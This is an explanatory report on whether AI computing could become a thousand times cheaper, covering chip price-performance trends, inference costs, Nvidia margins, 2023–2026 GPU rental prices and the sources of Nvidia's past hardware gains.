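# Could AI computing become another thousand times cheaper? Cost-performance trends and what drives them

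## What a thousandfold gain would mean, and how AI computing is measured

The cost-performance of AI computing is the amount of useful work that AI hardware and software do per dollar. It has risen steeply since companies began building chips for AI, and how much further it can rise is one of the less settled inputs to AI forecasts. One version of the question is whether the computing that large, general-purpose AI systems need could become about a thousand times cheaper than it was in 2026, by what means, and how soon.

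When a dollar buys more computing, a developer on a fixed budget can train a larger model, test more ideas, or run more copies of a finished model. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the inputs to AI, regards computing as essential to large training runs and to the experiments that lead to further progress. Some forecasts depend directly on computing. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of fast AI development, measures computing mainly by arithmetic but switches to memory speed for running AI research agents. The choice of unit matters because a chip's arithmetic speed can improve much more than its memory speed.

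Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. Nobody can yet price the computing it would need, so the evidence concerns the workloads that seem closest: training very large models, reinforcement learning, and running agents that process long stretches of text at once. A developer first trains a model to predict a vast body of text, then uses reinforcement learning to teach it to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to good results, so generating attempts accounts for a large part of the cost. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, calling other software and reading the results.

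### What the hardware does

*All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, starts from the point that running a language model is mostly a long series of matrix multiplications. A matrix is a grid of numbers. The model's large matrices hold its parameters, or weights, whose values are learned in training. Text enters as tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and the hardware turns each token into a list of numbers and multiplies it through the matrices in turn. Each parameter in use requires one multiplication and one addition per token. A model that uses 32 billion parameters for each token therefore needs about 64 billion operations to process it, plus the work of attention, the step that relates each token to the earlier ones.

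An AI accelerator is a chip designed to multiply matrices very fast. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* describes Google's accelerator, the TPU, as a core that specialises in matrix multiplication, attached to a stack of fast memory. Nvidia's GPUs, which descend from graphics chips, have much the same design. The fast memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked chips that sit beside the processor in the same package. An accelerator's capabilities depend on how many operations it performs per second, how much data its memory holds, and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the memory and the arithmetic units. Makers advertise peak throughput, the most operations per second that the specification allows. Real workloads reach only a share of that peak, called the utilisation.

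These chips can do arithmetic much faster than they can read numbers from memory. Nvidia's B200 has 180 gigabytes of HBM, a bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second and a peak of 9,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. Reading its whole memory once therefore takes about 22 milliseconds. In that time the chip could do roughly 200 trillion operations, or more than 500 for every 4-bit number it read. A workload that does only a few operations on each number leaves most of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused.

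Precision is the number of bits used to store each number. Shorter numbers take less memory and less time to move, and the circuits that multiply them are smaller. Halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's throughput, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Common formats have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which leaves little room for further reductions.

### Training, prefill and decode

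Training creates a model, and inference is running it afterwards. A training run lasts weeks, and its operator cares only about total tokens per second. In inference, latency, the delay that a user notices, also matters. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* treats inference as two tasks.

In prefill, the model reads its whole input in parallel. Each weight fetched from memory is used for hundreds or thousands of tokens at once, so arithmetic limits the speed, much as in training. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time because each token depends on those before it. The chip must fetch the weights again for every step and does very little arithmetic with them. Operators reduce this waste by batching many users' requests together, so that each fetch of the weights serves all of them.

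Batching doesn't help with the KV cache, the store of intermediate results that lets a model attend to earlier text without recomputing it, because every conversation has its own. For Meta's LLaMA 2-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, the cache for a single conversation of 8,192 tokens takes 6.7 gigabytes. The weights take 26 gigabytes, so the caches for four such conversations take more memory than the weights. Newer designs have much smaller caches. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts the cache at about 0.28 gigabytes for 8,000 tokens in Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters that stores its cache at half the precision of the LLaMA example.

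Kimi K2.6 is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides most of its parameters into groups called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. Only 32 billion of its trillion parameters are active for any one token, so it needs about a thirtieth of the arithmetic of a same-size model that uses all its parameters. But the system must still hold all trillion parameters in memory, about 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each, and with a large batch of users almost every expert is used in every step. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, therefore say the design helps training but burdens inference.

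A price per token means little without the context length, because the same chips produce far fewer tokens when contexts are long. Epoch AI estimated how much all the Blackwell-generation chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could produce if they ran only Kimi K2.6. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, they could produce 20 billion output tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens of input, they could produce 500 million, a fortieth as many. Context also builds up when an agent calls a model repeatedly. The agent rereads the accumulated cache at each call, so the total reading grows with the square of the number of calls.

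### Three quantities that could improve a thousandfold

The simplest measure is peak operations per dollar, a form of price-performance (computing performance per dollar of hardware). Any such figure depends on how performance is defined and whose price is used. For performance, Epoch AI multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does twice as many operations on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones therefore scores the same on both, whereas a plain count of operations would show a doubling. For price, Epoch AI uses what the chip's owner paid. That includes Nvidia's profit margin on Nvidia's chips, but Google's chips are counted at roughly what Google pays its manufacturing partners. By late 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered 5.9 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's older H100, and Nvidia's newer GB300 offered 2.3 times, but some of Google's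 lead comes from this difference in how prices are counted.

A buyer who wants text cares more about how many tokens a dollar buys from a fixed model. The inverse is the cost per token, which is the full cost of producing one unit of text with a given model at a given speed. It depends on utilisation, memory, networking, electricity and software. Epoch AI's model of inference, fitted to 111 test runs, implied that the chips achieved 65% of their peak arithmetic and 30% of their peak bandwidth, though the bandwidth figure also includes the effect of time the chips spent passing data to one another. Ma and Patterson note that Nvidia's chips gained 80-fold in 64-bit arithmetic between 2012 and 2022 but only 17-fold in bandwidth, so peak arithmetic can overstate the performance of a chip used mainly for decode. It can also understate progress. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's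 capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include the purchase of more chips, but the difference between them comes from chips and software that get more agent work out of each unit of peak arithmetic.

Cost at fixed capability is the cost of reaching a given level of task performance with whichever model does so most cheaply, so the model can change as well. This cost has fallen faster than the other measures. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) find in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of about five to ten a year. That fall already includes gains in the other measures, since a cheaper chip makes every model on it cheaper to run. Multiplying it by a gain in hardware therefore counts the hardware twice.

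An invented example shows how much the three can differ. Suppose that a new chip costs twice as much as the old one, does four times as many operations per second and reads its memory three times as fast, and that the chip is the only cost.

- Peak operations per dollar have doubled.
- Memory speed limits a company that uses the chip to write text with its old model. It gets three times the tokens for twice the money, a gain of 1.5.
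- A researcher then trains a new model that passes the same tests with the same number of tokens but reads a quarter as much memory for each. The cost of passing those tests has fallen sixfold.

If every chip generation repeated this pattern, peak operations per dollar would increase a thousandfold after ten generations, and tokens per dollar from the fixed model would do so after about seventeen. The cost of a fixed level of capability would fall to a thousandth after four generations.

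Market prices complicate the measurement of computing costs because they also reflect demand and profit. In November 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that token prices had fallen nearly 60% since May. But according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026), she also said that customers renewing long rentals of Nvidia's older Hopper chips were paying up to twice their original rate.

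### How long it takes, and which gains multiply

A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year stands at (1 + g)^t times its starting value after t years. Setting that equal to 1,000 and solving for t gives

t = ln(1000) / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln(1000) is about 6.9. Doubling every two years means a g of about 0.41, and a thousandfold gain then takes about 20 years. At tenfold a year, g is 9 and the wait is 3 years. Two forecasters can accept both rates and still disagree by 17 years if one has chips in mind and the other has capability. The formula assumes a constant rate, and slow rates are punishing: at 20% a year the wait is 38 years.

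Independent improvements multiply, so three separate tenfold gains make a thousandfold one. Epoch AI has broken down the growth in computing used for large training runs since 2018 into three such factors. Each year the chips became 1.41 times as fast, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and runs lasted 1.53 times as long. The product is about 3.6, reasonably close to the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly. The two figures differ because the records for some models are incomplete.

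Gains from overlapping factors can't simply be multiplied together. Suppose a chip handles 4-bit numbers twice as fast as 8-bit ones, and a new method lets a model work in 4 bits without losing quality. An analyst who credits each with a doubling would calculate a fourfold gain. The actual gain is twofold, because the chip's faster mode is useless without the method and the method saves no arithmetic time without the chip. Multiplying also overstates the gain when there is a bottleneck, since doubling the speed of arithmetic does almost nothing for a workload limited by memory speed.

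*The Next 1000x Cost Saving of LLM*, a personal essay from November 2025, tries to respect both limits. It forecasts the gains of the next three years as a product of five factors: 2 for memory, 2 for chip manufacturing and design, 5 for combining specialised chips, 10 for models and algorithms, and 10 for the software that steers agents. Compilers and inference software have no separate factor because the hardware factors already include their effect. The product is 2,000, before an allowance for more expensive memory and chips. These factors are for the applications the essay expects in three years' time. For the applications of 2025, it gives 2, 1.25, 2.5, 4 and 4, which multiply to 100, so the choice of workload alone changes the result twentyfold.

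### Cheaper computing, more computing, and the 2026 baseline

The world's AI computing can grow a thousandfold without becoming any cheaper, so only gains per dollar count towards the thousandfold in question. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computing used for frontier training runs grows by a factor of 5 a year and the cost of those runs by a factor of 3.5. Dividing 5 by 3.5 gives a gain of only about 1.4 times a year from cheaper computing, and higher spending accounts for the rest. Similarly, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in 2024 and again in 2025, while its computing grew about fourfold each year, so better hardware added only about a third on top of the tripling.

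The baseline is Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which succeeded Hopper. In the last quarter of 2025, its two main products, the GB200 and GB300, accounted for about four-fifths of the chip spending that Epoch AI tracks. Nvidia sells both in racks of 72 chips. A GB200 rack can perform up to 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, and has 13.4 terabytes of HBM and 576 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth. A GB300 rack can perform 50% more of these operations and has more memory, but the same bandwidth. The next generation, Rubin, has already begun to ship. It brought in about $20 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 25, 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Because the baseline is Blackwell, any improvement Rubin makes in computing per dollar counts towards the thousandfold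 gain.

Kimi K2.6 can serve as the fixed model because its design is public. In May 2026 it was 8 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, so cost at fixed capability is instead measured at the level of that year's leading models. Their makers mostly keep the scale of training secret, but in December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. A single GB200 rack running at its 4-bit peak would need about 4.4 years to perform 10^26 operations, and real training would take longer because it uses higher precision and has lower utilisation. After a thousandfold gain in peak operations per dollar, a rack at the same price would need a little over a day and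 a half at its peak.

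## Hardware prices: how much computing a dollar has bought

Peak operations per dollar has the longest record of the three quantities, because chip makers publish the speed of their products and there are some records of what buyers paid. At the rates researchers have estimated, a thousandfold gain would take from about 15 years to more than 40. Much of that spread comes from which chips researchers include and how they count operations.

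### Estimates up to 2021

AI forecasters often assume that computing will keep getting cheaper at its usual rate. Grace (2017) checked this assumption for AI Impacts, a research group, using the theoretical speeds of GPUs and a public collection of benchmark results. Over the previous couple of decades, computing had become ten times cheaper about every four years. In the newer data, a tenfold price drop was taking about 12 years. At that rate, computing would take 36 years to become a thousand times cheaper, instead of 12. Grace considered this result tentative because the published prices and speeds conflicted almost everywhere.

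Later estimates disagreed just as much. In 2018 the Median Group, another research group, estimated that GPU price-performance doubled every 1.5 years. In 2019 Bergal estimated that it doubled every 4.4 years for 32-bit arithmetic but every 1.8 years for one kind of 16-bit arithmetic. The 1.8-year estimate was based on nine data points.

In 2022 Epoch AI made a new estimate using more data. It merged two existing datasets, removed duplicates, and dropped GPUs released before 2006, partly because they were not built for general computing. That left 470 GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, released between 2006 and 2021. Epoch AI divided each GPU's peak 32-bit throughput by its price and fitted an exponential trend. Price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. This was slower than the Median Group's estimate and faster than Grace's.

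Only 26 of the 470 were GPUs that researchers had commonly used for machine learning. Their price-performance doubled every 2.07 years, but the uncertainty interval ran from 1.54 to 3.13 years, so the difference from the whole set could be chance. Epoch AI also suggested that laboratories had moved from mid-range to top GPUs, which would make the trend look faster than the improvement in the GPUs themselves. When Epoch AI kept only the GPUs with the best price-performance in each month, the doubling time lengthened to 2.95 years. It settled on an estimate of about 2.5 years and thought anything under 2 years implausible.

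### The record since 2023

The chips that companies have bought since then have improved faster. In 2026 Epoch AI studied 24 AI chips, this time weighting each by its share of spending. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it divided the total performance of the chips sold by what buyers had spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. The fitted trend is a 49% increase in performance per dollar each year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Without adjusting for inflation, it is 45%.

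| Chips and period | Doubling time | Years to a thousandfold at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 2.46 years | 25 |
| 26 GPUs used for machine learning | 2.07 years | 21 |
| 57 GPUs that led in price-performance | 2.95 years | 29 |
| 24 AI chips weighted by sales, 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | 17 |

The 49% annual growth was uneven over these three years. Until the middle of 2024, the average rose by only 6% a year, because most of the money went on the H100 and the closely related H200, and the H100's price fell slowly, from about $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. After the Blackwell generation arrived, the average roughly doubled each year. In the last quarter of 2024, buyers spent $19.6 billion on H100s and H200s and $7.7 billion on the new GB200, which offered nearly twice the performance per dollar. A year later, they spent $0.6 billion on the older chips and $47.5 billion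 on the GB200 and GB300.

The series contains one change of generation, so the estimated growth rate depends on how the trend line is fitted around it. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives a 2.5-fold increase in under three years, or about 40% a year. The average grew by only about 2% between the last two quarters because Blackwell chips already accounted for most of the spending. A further rise required a new generation of chips or a switch by buyers to cheaper suppliers. There has been some sign of switching. Epoch AI estimates that shipments of Google's TPUs through its partner Broadcom rose by about 65% in a single quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips. At the prices Epoch AI uses, a shift towards TPUs raises the average even if no chip improves.

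### The P100, the GB300 and the question of precision

Epoch AI also compares the GB300 with a much older chip, Nvidia's P100 from 2016. In 2025 dollars, a GB300 costs about 5.5 times the P100's launch price and has about 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. Over the roughly nine years between the two chips, that is again close to 49% a year. This makes it less likely that the recent rate is peculiar to the Blackwell launch, although two chips from either end of a decade are weak evidence for a trend.

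The 200-fold figure weights each operation by its number of bits. A plain count of operations gives a very different answer:

- A GB300 rack can do 1,080 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second with 72 chips, or 15 quadrillion per chip. Multiplied by 4 bits, that is a score of 60 quadrillion.
- Dividing by 200 gives the P100 a score of about 300 trillion. Its fastest format was 16 bits, so it could do roughly 19 trillion operations a second.
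- Counted regardless of bit width, then, the GB300 does about 800 times as many operations as the P100, a gain of the same order as the thousandfold per chip that Nvidia has reported over a decade.
- Dividing 800 by the 5.5-fold increase in price gives about 145 times as many operations per dollar, or 74% a year.

The difference between 37 and 145 comes entirely from the move from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers. A developer whose model works just as well in 4 bits gets the larger gain, which the bit-weighted measure does not show, while one who still needs 16 bits gets a gain closer to 37. The smaller figure is the safer starting point for a forecast, because another fourfold gain from the same source would require storing each number in a single bit.

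Weighting by bits doesn't fully remove the problem. The GB300's score is based on its 4-bit speed, which is 50% higher than the GB200's. An owner who runs models in 8 bits benefits from that increase only to the extent that Nvidia also raised the 8-bit speed. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts only 32-bit operations. That keeps the unit constant, but modern training mostly uses shorter numbers, so a 32-bit series misses much of what makers designed newer chips to do.

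### Price and production cost

A chip's price can be well above its production cost. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, Nvidia spent about $25 on making its products for every $100 that customers paid. Its reported gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct production costs, was 75.0%, up from 72.5% a year earlier. The margin was 74.8% in the next quarter, according to Tom's Hardware.

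Margins used to be lower. IBTimes UK's *'Freefall'* gives 64.9% for Nvidia's fiscal year 2022 and 56.9% for fiscal 2023, when demand was weak. At 56.9%, a product that cost $43 to make sold for $100. At 75%, it would sell for about $172. Relative to their production cost, Nvidia's products are thus about 1.7 times as expensive as in fiscal 2023 and 1.4 times as expensive as in fiscal 2022. These margins cover everything Nvidia sells, so the figure for AI chips alone may differ, but it is clear enough that the cost of producing computing has fallen faster than its price.

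If competition forced Nvidia to sell at cost, buyers would get four times as much computing for their money. That gain could happen only once, and a thousandfold improvement would still require another factor of 250 from other sources.

Margins also affect the comparison between companies, because Epoch AI counts Google's and Amazon's chips at what the two companies pay for them. On that basis, Nvidia's GB300 delivers 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar, compared with 4.4 times for Amazon's Trainium2 and 5.9 times for Google's TPU v6e. Pricing the GB300 at a quarter of its sale price, to remove Nvidia's margin, would raise its figure to about 9.3 times, ahead of both. This calculation is rough because it applies Nvidia's company-wide margin to one chip, but it suggests that Google's apparent lead has more to do with who keeps the profit than with cheaper chipmaking. Outside customers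 who rent a TPU through Google's cloud also pay Google's margin, which Epoch AI's figures leave out.

### Rents and memory prices, 2023 to 2026

Many AI companies rent their chips by the hour, and rents react to shortages faster than purchase prices do. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* comes with a price history for the H100. The ranges below cover the middle half of the market for one-year contracts.

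| Period | Dollars per H100 per hour |
|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 2.70–3.40 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 2.20–2.50 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 |

Until late 2025, the decline looked normal for an aging computer chip. The middle of the range then rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, though most people in the market had expected prices to fall faster as Blackwell systems arrived. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) attributes the rise to a surge in demand, especially from AI agents that work through long tasks and from users generating images and video. AI laboratories renewed the contracts on their old H100s, so few came back onto the market.

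Rising memory prices made the shortage worse. They had already been rising for several quarters, and in early 2026 SemiAnalysis expected contract prices for the ordinary memory that sits alongside a server's processors to reach about four times their level of a year before for LPDDR5 and five times for DDR5. Server makers then raised their own prices by much more than the memory had cost them. As a result, some operators postponed or gave up new data centres, which kept even more chips off the rental market. The Los Angeles Times' *With token prices collapsing and regulation rising, AI’s pricing power looks fragile* (2026) reported in July that suppliers of HBM had also sold out through 2026. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and capacity grew from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters, and Tom's Hardware reports that the latest increase came mainly from multi-year memory agreements.

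Rents kept rising for most of the year. Ornn Data figures reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* put the increase since January at 35% for the H100, 120% for the newer B200 and 160% for the H200. On October 1 the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly list prices from $3.85 to $4.50 for an H100 and from $7.85 to $9.50 for a B300, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026).

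Then the newest chips became slightly cheaper to rent. On one index, a B300 cost $4.55 an hour in late 2025, $7.72 at the end of October 2026 and $7.19 in late November. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* attributes the dip to new US export rules, which left Asian data centres with capacity they had meant to rent to Chinese companies. SemiAnalysis also reported that contract prices for the B300 and GB300 fell by 10% in November. Elon Musk replied that prices were falling for small blocks, below about 5,000 chips, but that his company SpaceX was seeing them rise significantly for large, well-connected blocks (IBTimes UK, *'Actually Online Right Now'*).

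How far the shortage reversed the fall in prices depends on the chip. Applying Ornn's 35% rise to the January contract price puts the H100 at about $2.40 by the autumn of 2026, roughly a fifth below its price in the first half of 2023. By this rough estimate, which combines two different series, the shortage undid about half of the earlier fall. For the B300, the shortage reversed the fall completely, since a rent 58% higher than a year before more than cancels a year of improvement at 49%. The 49% excludes the server price rises of 2026 because Epoch AI's purchase series ends in 2025.

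Renters also gain from moving to a newer chip generation, though less than buyers do. On Nebius's October price list, a B300 costs 2.1 times as much per hour as an H100. The GB300, which uses the same processor as the B300, has about 3.8 times the H100's bit-weighted performance. A dollar of rent therefore buys roughly 1.8 times as much computing on the newer chip, compared with 2.3 times as much for a dollar spent on buying the hardware.

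### What a rack costs to own

A rough budget for a GB300 rack shows what computing costs beyond the chips. It covers five years, the most common length for the largest rental deals. Epoch AI's figures imply a price of about $42,000 per chip. SemiAnalysis equates 100 megawatts of capacity with about 48,000 GB300 chips, which works out to 2.1 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the surrounding equipment, or 150 kilowatts per rack. Networking, storage and other equipment are assumed to cost half as much as the chips, and electricity is assumed to cost 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

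| Item | Cost over five years | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 72 chips | $3.0 million | 60% |
| Other equipment | $1.5 million | 30% |
| Electricity at constant full power | $0.5 million | 10% |

The total is about $5.1 million, or $1.60 per chip-hour. In late November, a B300 rented for more than four times that. The gap isn't all profit, because the budget leaves out the building, staff, interest and idle hours. But in a shortage, rents depend more on what customers will pay than on what the hardware cost.

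Electricity is only 10% of the total cost, but a thousandfold reduction would require cutting it too. All the work that one rack does in five years would have to cost about $5,000, and the electricity alone now costs a hundred times as much, so even free hardware would not be enough. Unless power became far cheaper, chips would also have to do each operation with about a hundredth of the energy. Doubling the allowance for other equipment changes that requirement only to about an eightieth.

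### Demand, and the limits of price records

The shortage may not be over. Epoch AI estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips could produce with a fixed model grows about 3.4-fold a year. Demand is harder to measure, but Google's token count and an estimate for all providers combined have both been growing around tenfold a year. To estimate possible demand, Epoch AI started with the heaviest users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, and Apple reportedly lets some of its engineers spend up to $300 a day. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it at similar rates, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

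The top of that range is eight times the 500 million tokens a second that the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce with very long inputs. With short inputs, those chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second, and demand would take about a year and a half to catch up with capacity if both growth rates held. Epoch AI treats the comparison cautiously because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models producing today's tokens are. If small models account for most of the growth, the strain on chip supply is much smaller than a tenfold rise in tokens suggests.

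Token prices have fallen while rents have risen. The Los Angeles Times reports that token prices have dropped by more than 90% since 2023, so a dollar buys over ten times as many tokens. Hardware price-performance improved by only 2.5 times between early 2023 and the end of 2025, so at least a factor of four must have come from better software and models, higher utilisation, thinner margins, or customers choosing cheaper models. Price data alone can't show how much each contributed. Silicon Data's index of what users pay nearly doubled between December 2025 and May 2026 and then dropped by almost 20%, but it is hard to interpret because it mixes prices with usage, and the company itself warns against reading it as a price.

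Purchase prices also don't measure how much work the buyer got done. Epoch AI's price studies use peak throughput from specification sheets, and the 2026 study counts chips when they are sold, whether or not they are in use yet. Rental prices may not reflect shortages, because cloud companies tend to leave hourly prices unchanged for long periods and run out of chips when demand rises. SemiAnalysis' composite index for the H100 was $2.79 in July 2025 and $2.80 in March 2026, even though hourly rentals had sold out by then. S&P Global Energy has begun to publish daily assessments in dollars per million output tokens as well as per GPU-hour, which should bring the record closer to useful work.

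Past prices have been a poor guide to future ones, even over a few months. In October 2025 the software company Cast AI predicted a sharp drop in GPU prices, noting that an H100 on Amazon's cloud had become 88% cheaper since January 2024 (Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse*). The price of one-year contracts for the same chip had fallen by less than half as much, and it reached its low that month and then rose.

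A year later the investor Ken Griffin gave a similar warning, comparing data centres to the fibre-optic cables that telecoms companies overbuilt around 2000. His argument has a sound basis. Renting out an installed chip for another hour costs its owner little, so owners with idle chips will accept very low rents. Computing could then become several times cheaper within months without any improvement in technology. But few companies would buy new chips at such rents, and the low prices would last only until demand absorbed the surplus, unless chips had also become cheaper to make and run.

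## How Nvidia's chips became a thousand times faster, and which steps can be repeated

Chip prices show how fast computing became cheaper, but not how engineers did it. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has broken down the engineering gains in several talks. His figures measure the peak throughput of one chip, so they must be adjusted for the chip's price to show operations per dollar.

Nvidia's K20X of 2012 could do 3.94 trillion operations a second. A decade later, the H100 could do 4,000 trillion, according to Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*. This thousandfold gain is nicknamed Huang's law, a name that Merritt, in *Heeding Huang's Law*, traces to the magazine IEEE Spectrum and to Nvidia's founder Jensen Huang. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) adds the B200, at 20,000 trillion, which brings the gain to about 5,000-fold in 12 years, or a doubling roughly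 every year.

Dally divides the gain into these factors:

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 |
| More complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Die area | – | 2 |
| Product of the factors | 1,000 | 4,800 |
| Ratio of the peak figures | 1,015 | 5,076 |

The products match the totals well, but the split between the factors is partly arbitrary because the first two overlap. In Dally's energy figures for an old 45-nanometre process, a 32-bit multiply-add took about 4.6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and fetching the instruction and its inputs took about 30 more. Switching to 16 bits cut the arithmetic to 1.5 picojoules, but if the other 30 stayed the same, the total fell by only 9%. Shorter numbers became valuable once Nvidia had reduced this overhead.

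### Less overhead per operation

Before a processor can do arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers it needs. This overhead is about the same whether the instruction does one multiplication or many, so Nvidia introduced instructions that do more arithmetic.

| Instruction | Energy for arithmetic | Overhead, as Dally gives it |
|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiply-add | 1.5 pJ | 2,000% |
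| Four multiply-adds | 6 pJ | 500% |
| 16-bit matrix multiplication | 110 pJ | 22% |
| 8-bit matrix multiplication | 160 pJ | 16% |

The biggest change came in 2017 with the V100. One of its instructions multiplies two 4×4 matrices and adds the result to a third, which takes 64 multiply-adds. Nvidia markets the circuits that do this as Tensor Cores. Including overhead, the energy per multiply-add fell from 31.5 picojoules to about 2.2, a factor of 14, which is close to the 12.5 in Dally's breakdown. An ordinary processor has far more overhead. Dally cites an ARM core that uses 250 picojoules for an instruction to add two 16-bit numbers, when the addition itself needs 0.032.

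Nvidia can't repeat this step because little overhead remains. In the last row of the table, overhead accounts for 30 of the 190 picojoules, so eliminating it would allow 1.19 times as much arithmetic for the same energy. (The table's first two percentages are overhead relative to arithmetic, but the last two are close to overhead's share of the total. If the 16% were relative to arithmetic, the gain would be 1.16 times.) Dally (2026), in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, puts the overhead in Nvidia's current GPUs at about 11%, so eliminating it would yield a gain of about 1.12 times.

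### Shorter numbers

A multiplier circuit multiplies every bit of one number by every bit of the other, as in long multiplication, so halving the length of both numbers cuts the work to about a quarter. In Dally's energy figures, multiplying two 32-bit integers takes 3.1 picojoules and multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 0.2.

Dally attributes a fourfold gain to the move from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers and another fourfold gain to the move from 16 bits to 8. Finished chips gain less from each step. The H100 does 1,000 trillion operations a second in 16 bits and 2,000 trillion in 8, and the B200's speed also only doubles from 8 bits to 4. One reason is that halving a number's length halves the energy needed to move it, rather than quartering it. In an experimental accelerator that Nvidia's researchers built, arithmetic used 47% of the energy, so even eliminating that energy use would have made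 the chip less than twice as efficient.

A 4-bit format can represent only 16 different values, and Nvidia needed two techniques to make it accurate enough. The first, clipping, packs those values into the range near zero, where most of a neural network's numbers lie, and rounds the few outliers to the nearest end of that range. Spreading the 16 values over the whole range would leave wide gaps where most of the numbers are. Dally estimates that clipping at the best point makes four bits almost as accurate as six. The second technique scales small groups of numbers separately. In Nvidia's NVFP4 format, every 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale factor. Dally says this is worth about another bit of accuracy, but it adds half a bit per number, so each 4-bit number takes 4.5 bits.

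The numbers can be halved only twice more, from 4 bits to 1, which would bring another fourfold gain if each halving doubled throughput. But the scale factors would take up a larger share of the memory. With numbers in groups of 16, their share would rise from a ninth at 4 bits to a fifth at 2 bits.

Dally expects formats well below four bits, though he declined to describe those planned for upcoming GPUs. He doesn't regard even one bit as the limit, citing arithmetic coding, a compression method that can average less than one bit per symbol. This compression would help a workload limited by memory speed but do much less for peak throughput, because the chip would normally have to decode the numbers before multiplying them.

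### Process, sparsity and die area

Nvidia moved from a 28-nanometre manufacturing process to one sold as 4-nanometre. Judging by the names, that is a sevenfold shrink, but Dally credits the process with only a threefold gain, based on performance per watt. He notes that the spacing of the metal wires also shrank by slightly less than a factor of three. He expects each future process to contribute less and chip design to contribute more.

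Sparsity here means skipping multiplications by weights that are zero. This is hard to do efficiently because zeros at random positions disrupt the regular flow of numbers through a chip, and Dally spent four or five years looking for a way. The solution, which Nvidia introduced with the A100 in 2020, was to force the zeros into a pattern. A developer sets two of every four neighbouring weights to zero and retrains the model so that the remaining weights compensate. The chip stores these weights and their positions, picks out the matching inputs and does half the multiplications.

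The headline figures assume that the developer has done all this. For ordinary dense matrices, the H100's peak is 2,000 trillion operations a second, not 4,000. The B200's is 10,000 trillion, half of Dally's figure, based on the 720 quadrillion operations a second of a 72-chip GB200 rack. An unpruned model does not get this twofold gain. A stricter pattern that kept one weight in four could double the gain again, and Dally lists lower density among his future directions.

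The last factor, die area, increases performance by adding silicon. A die is a piece of silicon cut from a wafer. The B200 joins two dies, each as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, a size called the reticle limit. Nvidia can put more dies in a package, and linking them closely saves some of the cost of connecting separate chips. But two dies need twice the silicon and more power, so doubling the speed this way barely improves performance per dollar. Dally says the real gain is 2,500-fold because the B200 is two dies.

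The B200's lead over the K20X therefore depends heavily on what one counts:

| Measure | B200 compared with K20X |
|---|---|
| Headline operations per second | 5,080 times |
| Dense operations | 2,540 times |
| Dense operations per die | 1,270 times |
| Dense operations per die, weighted by bits | 160 times |

The bit-weighted figure is an eighth of the one above it because it gives no credit for the move from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers.

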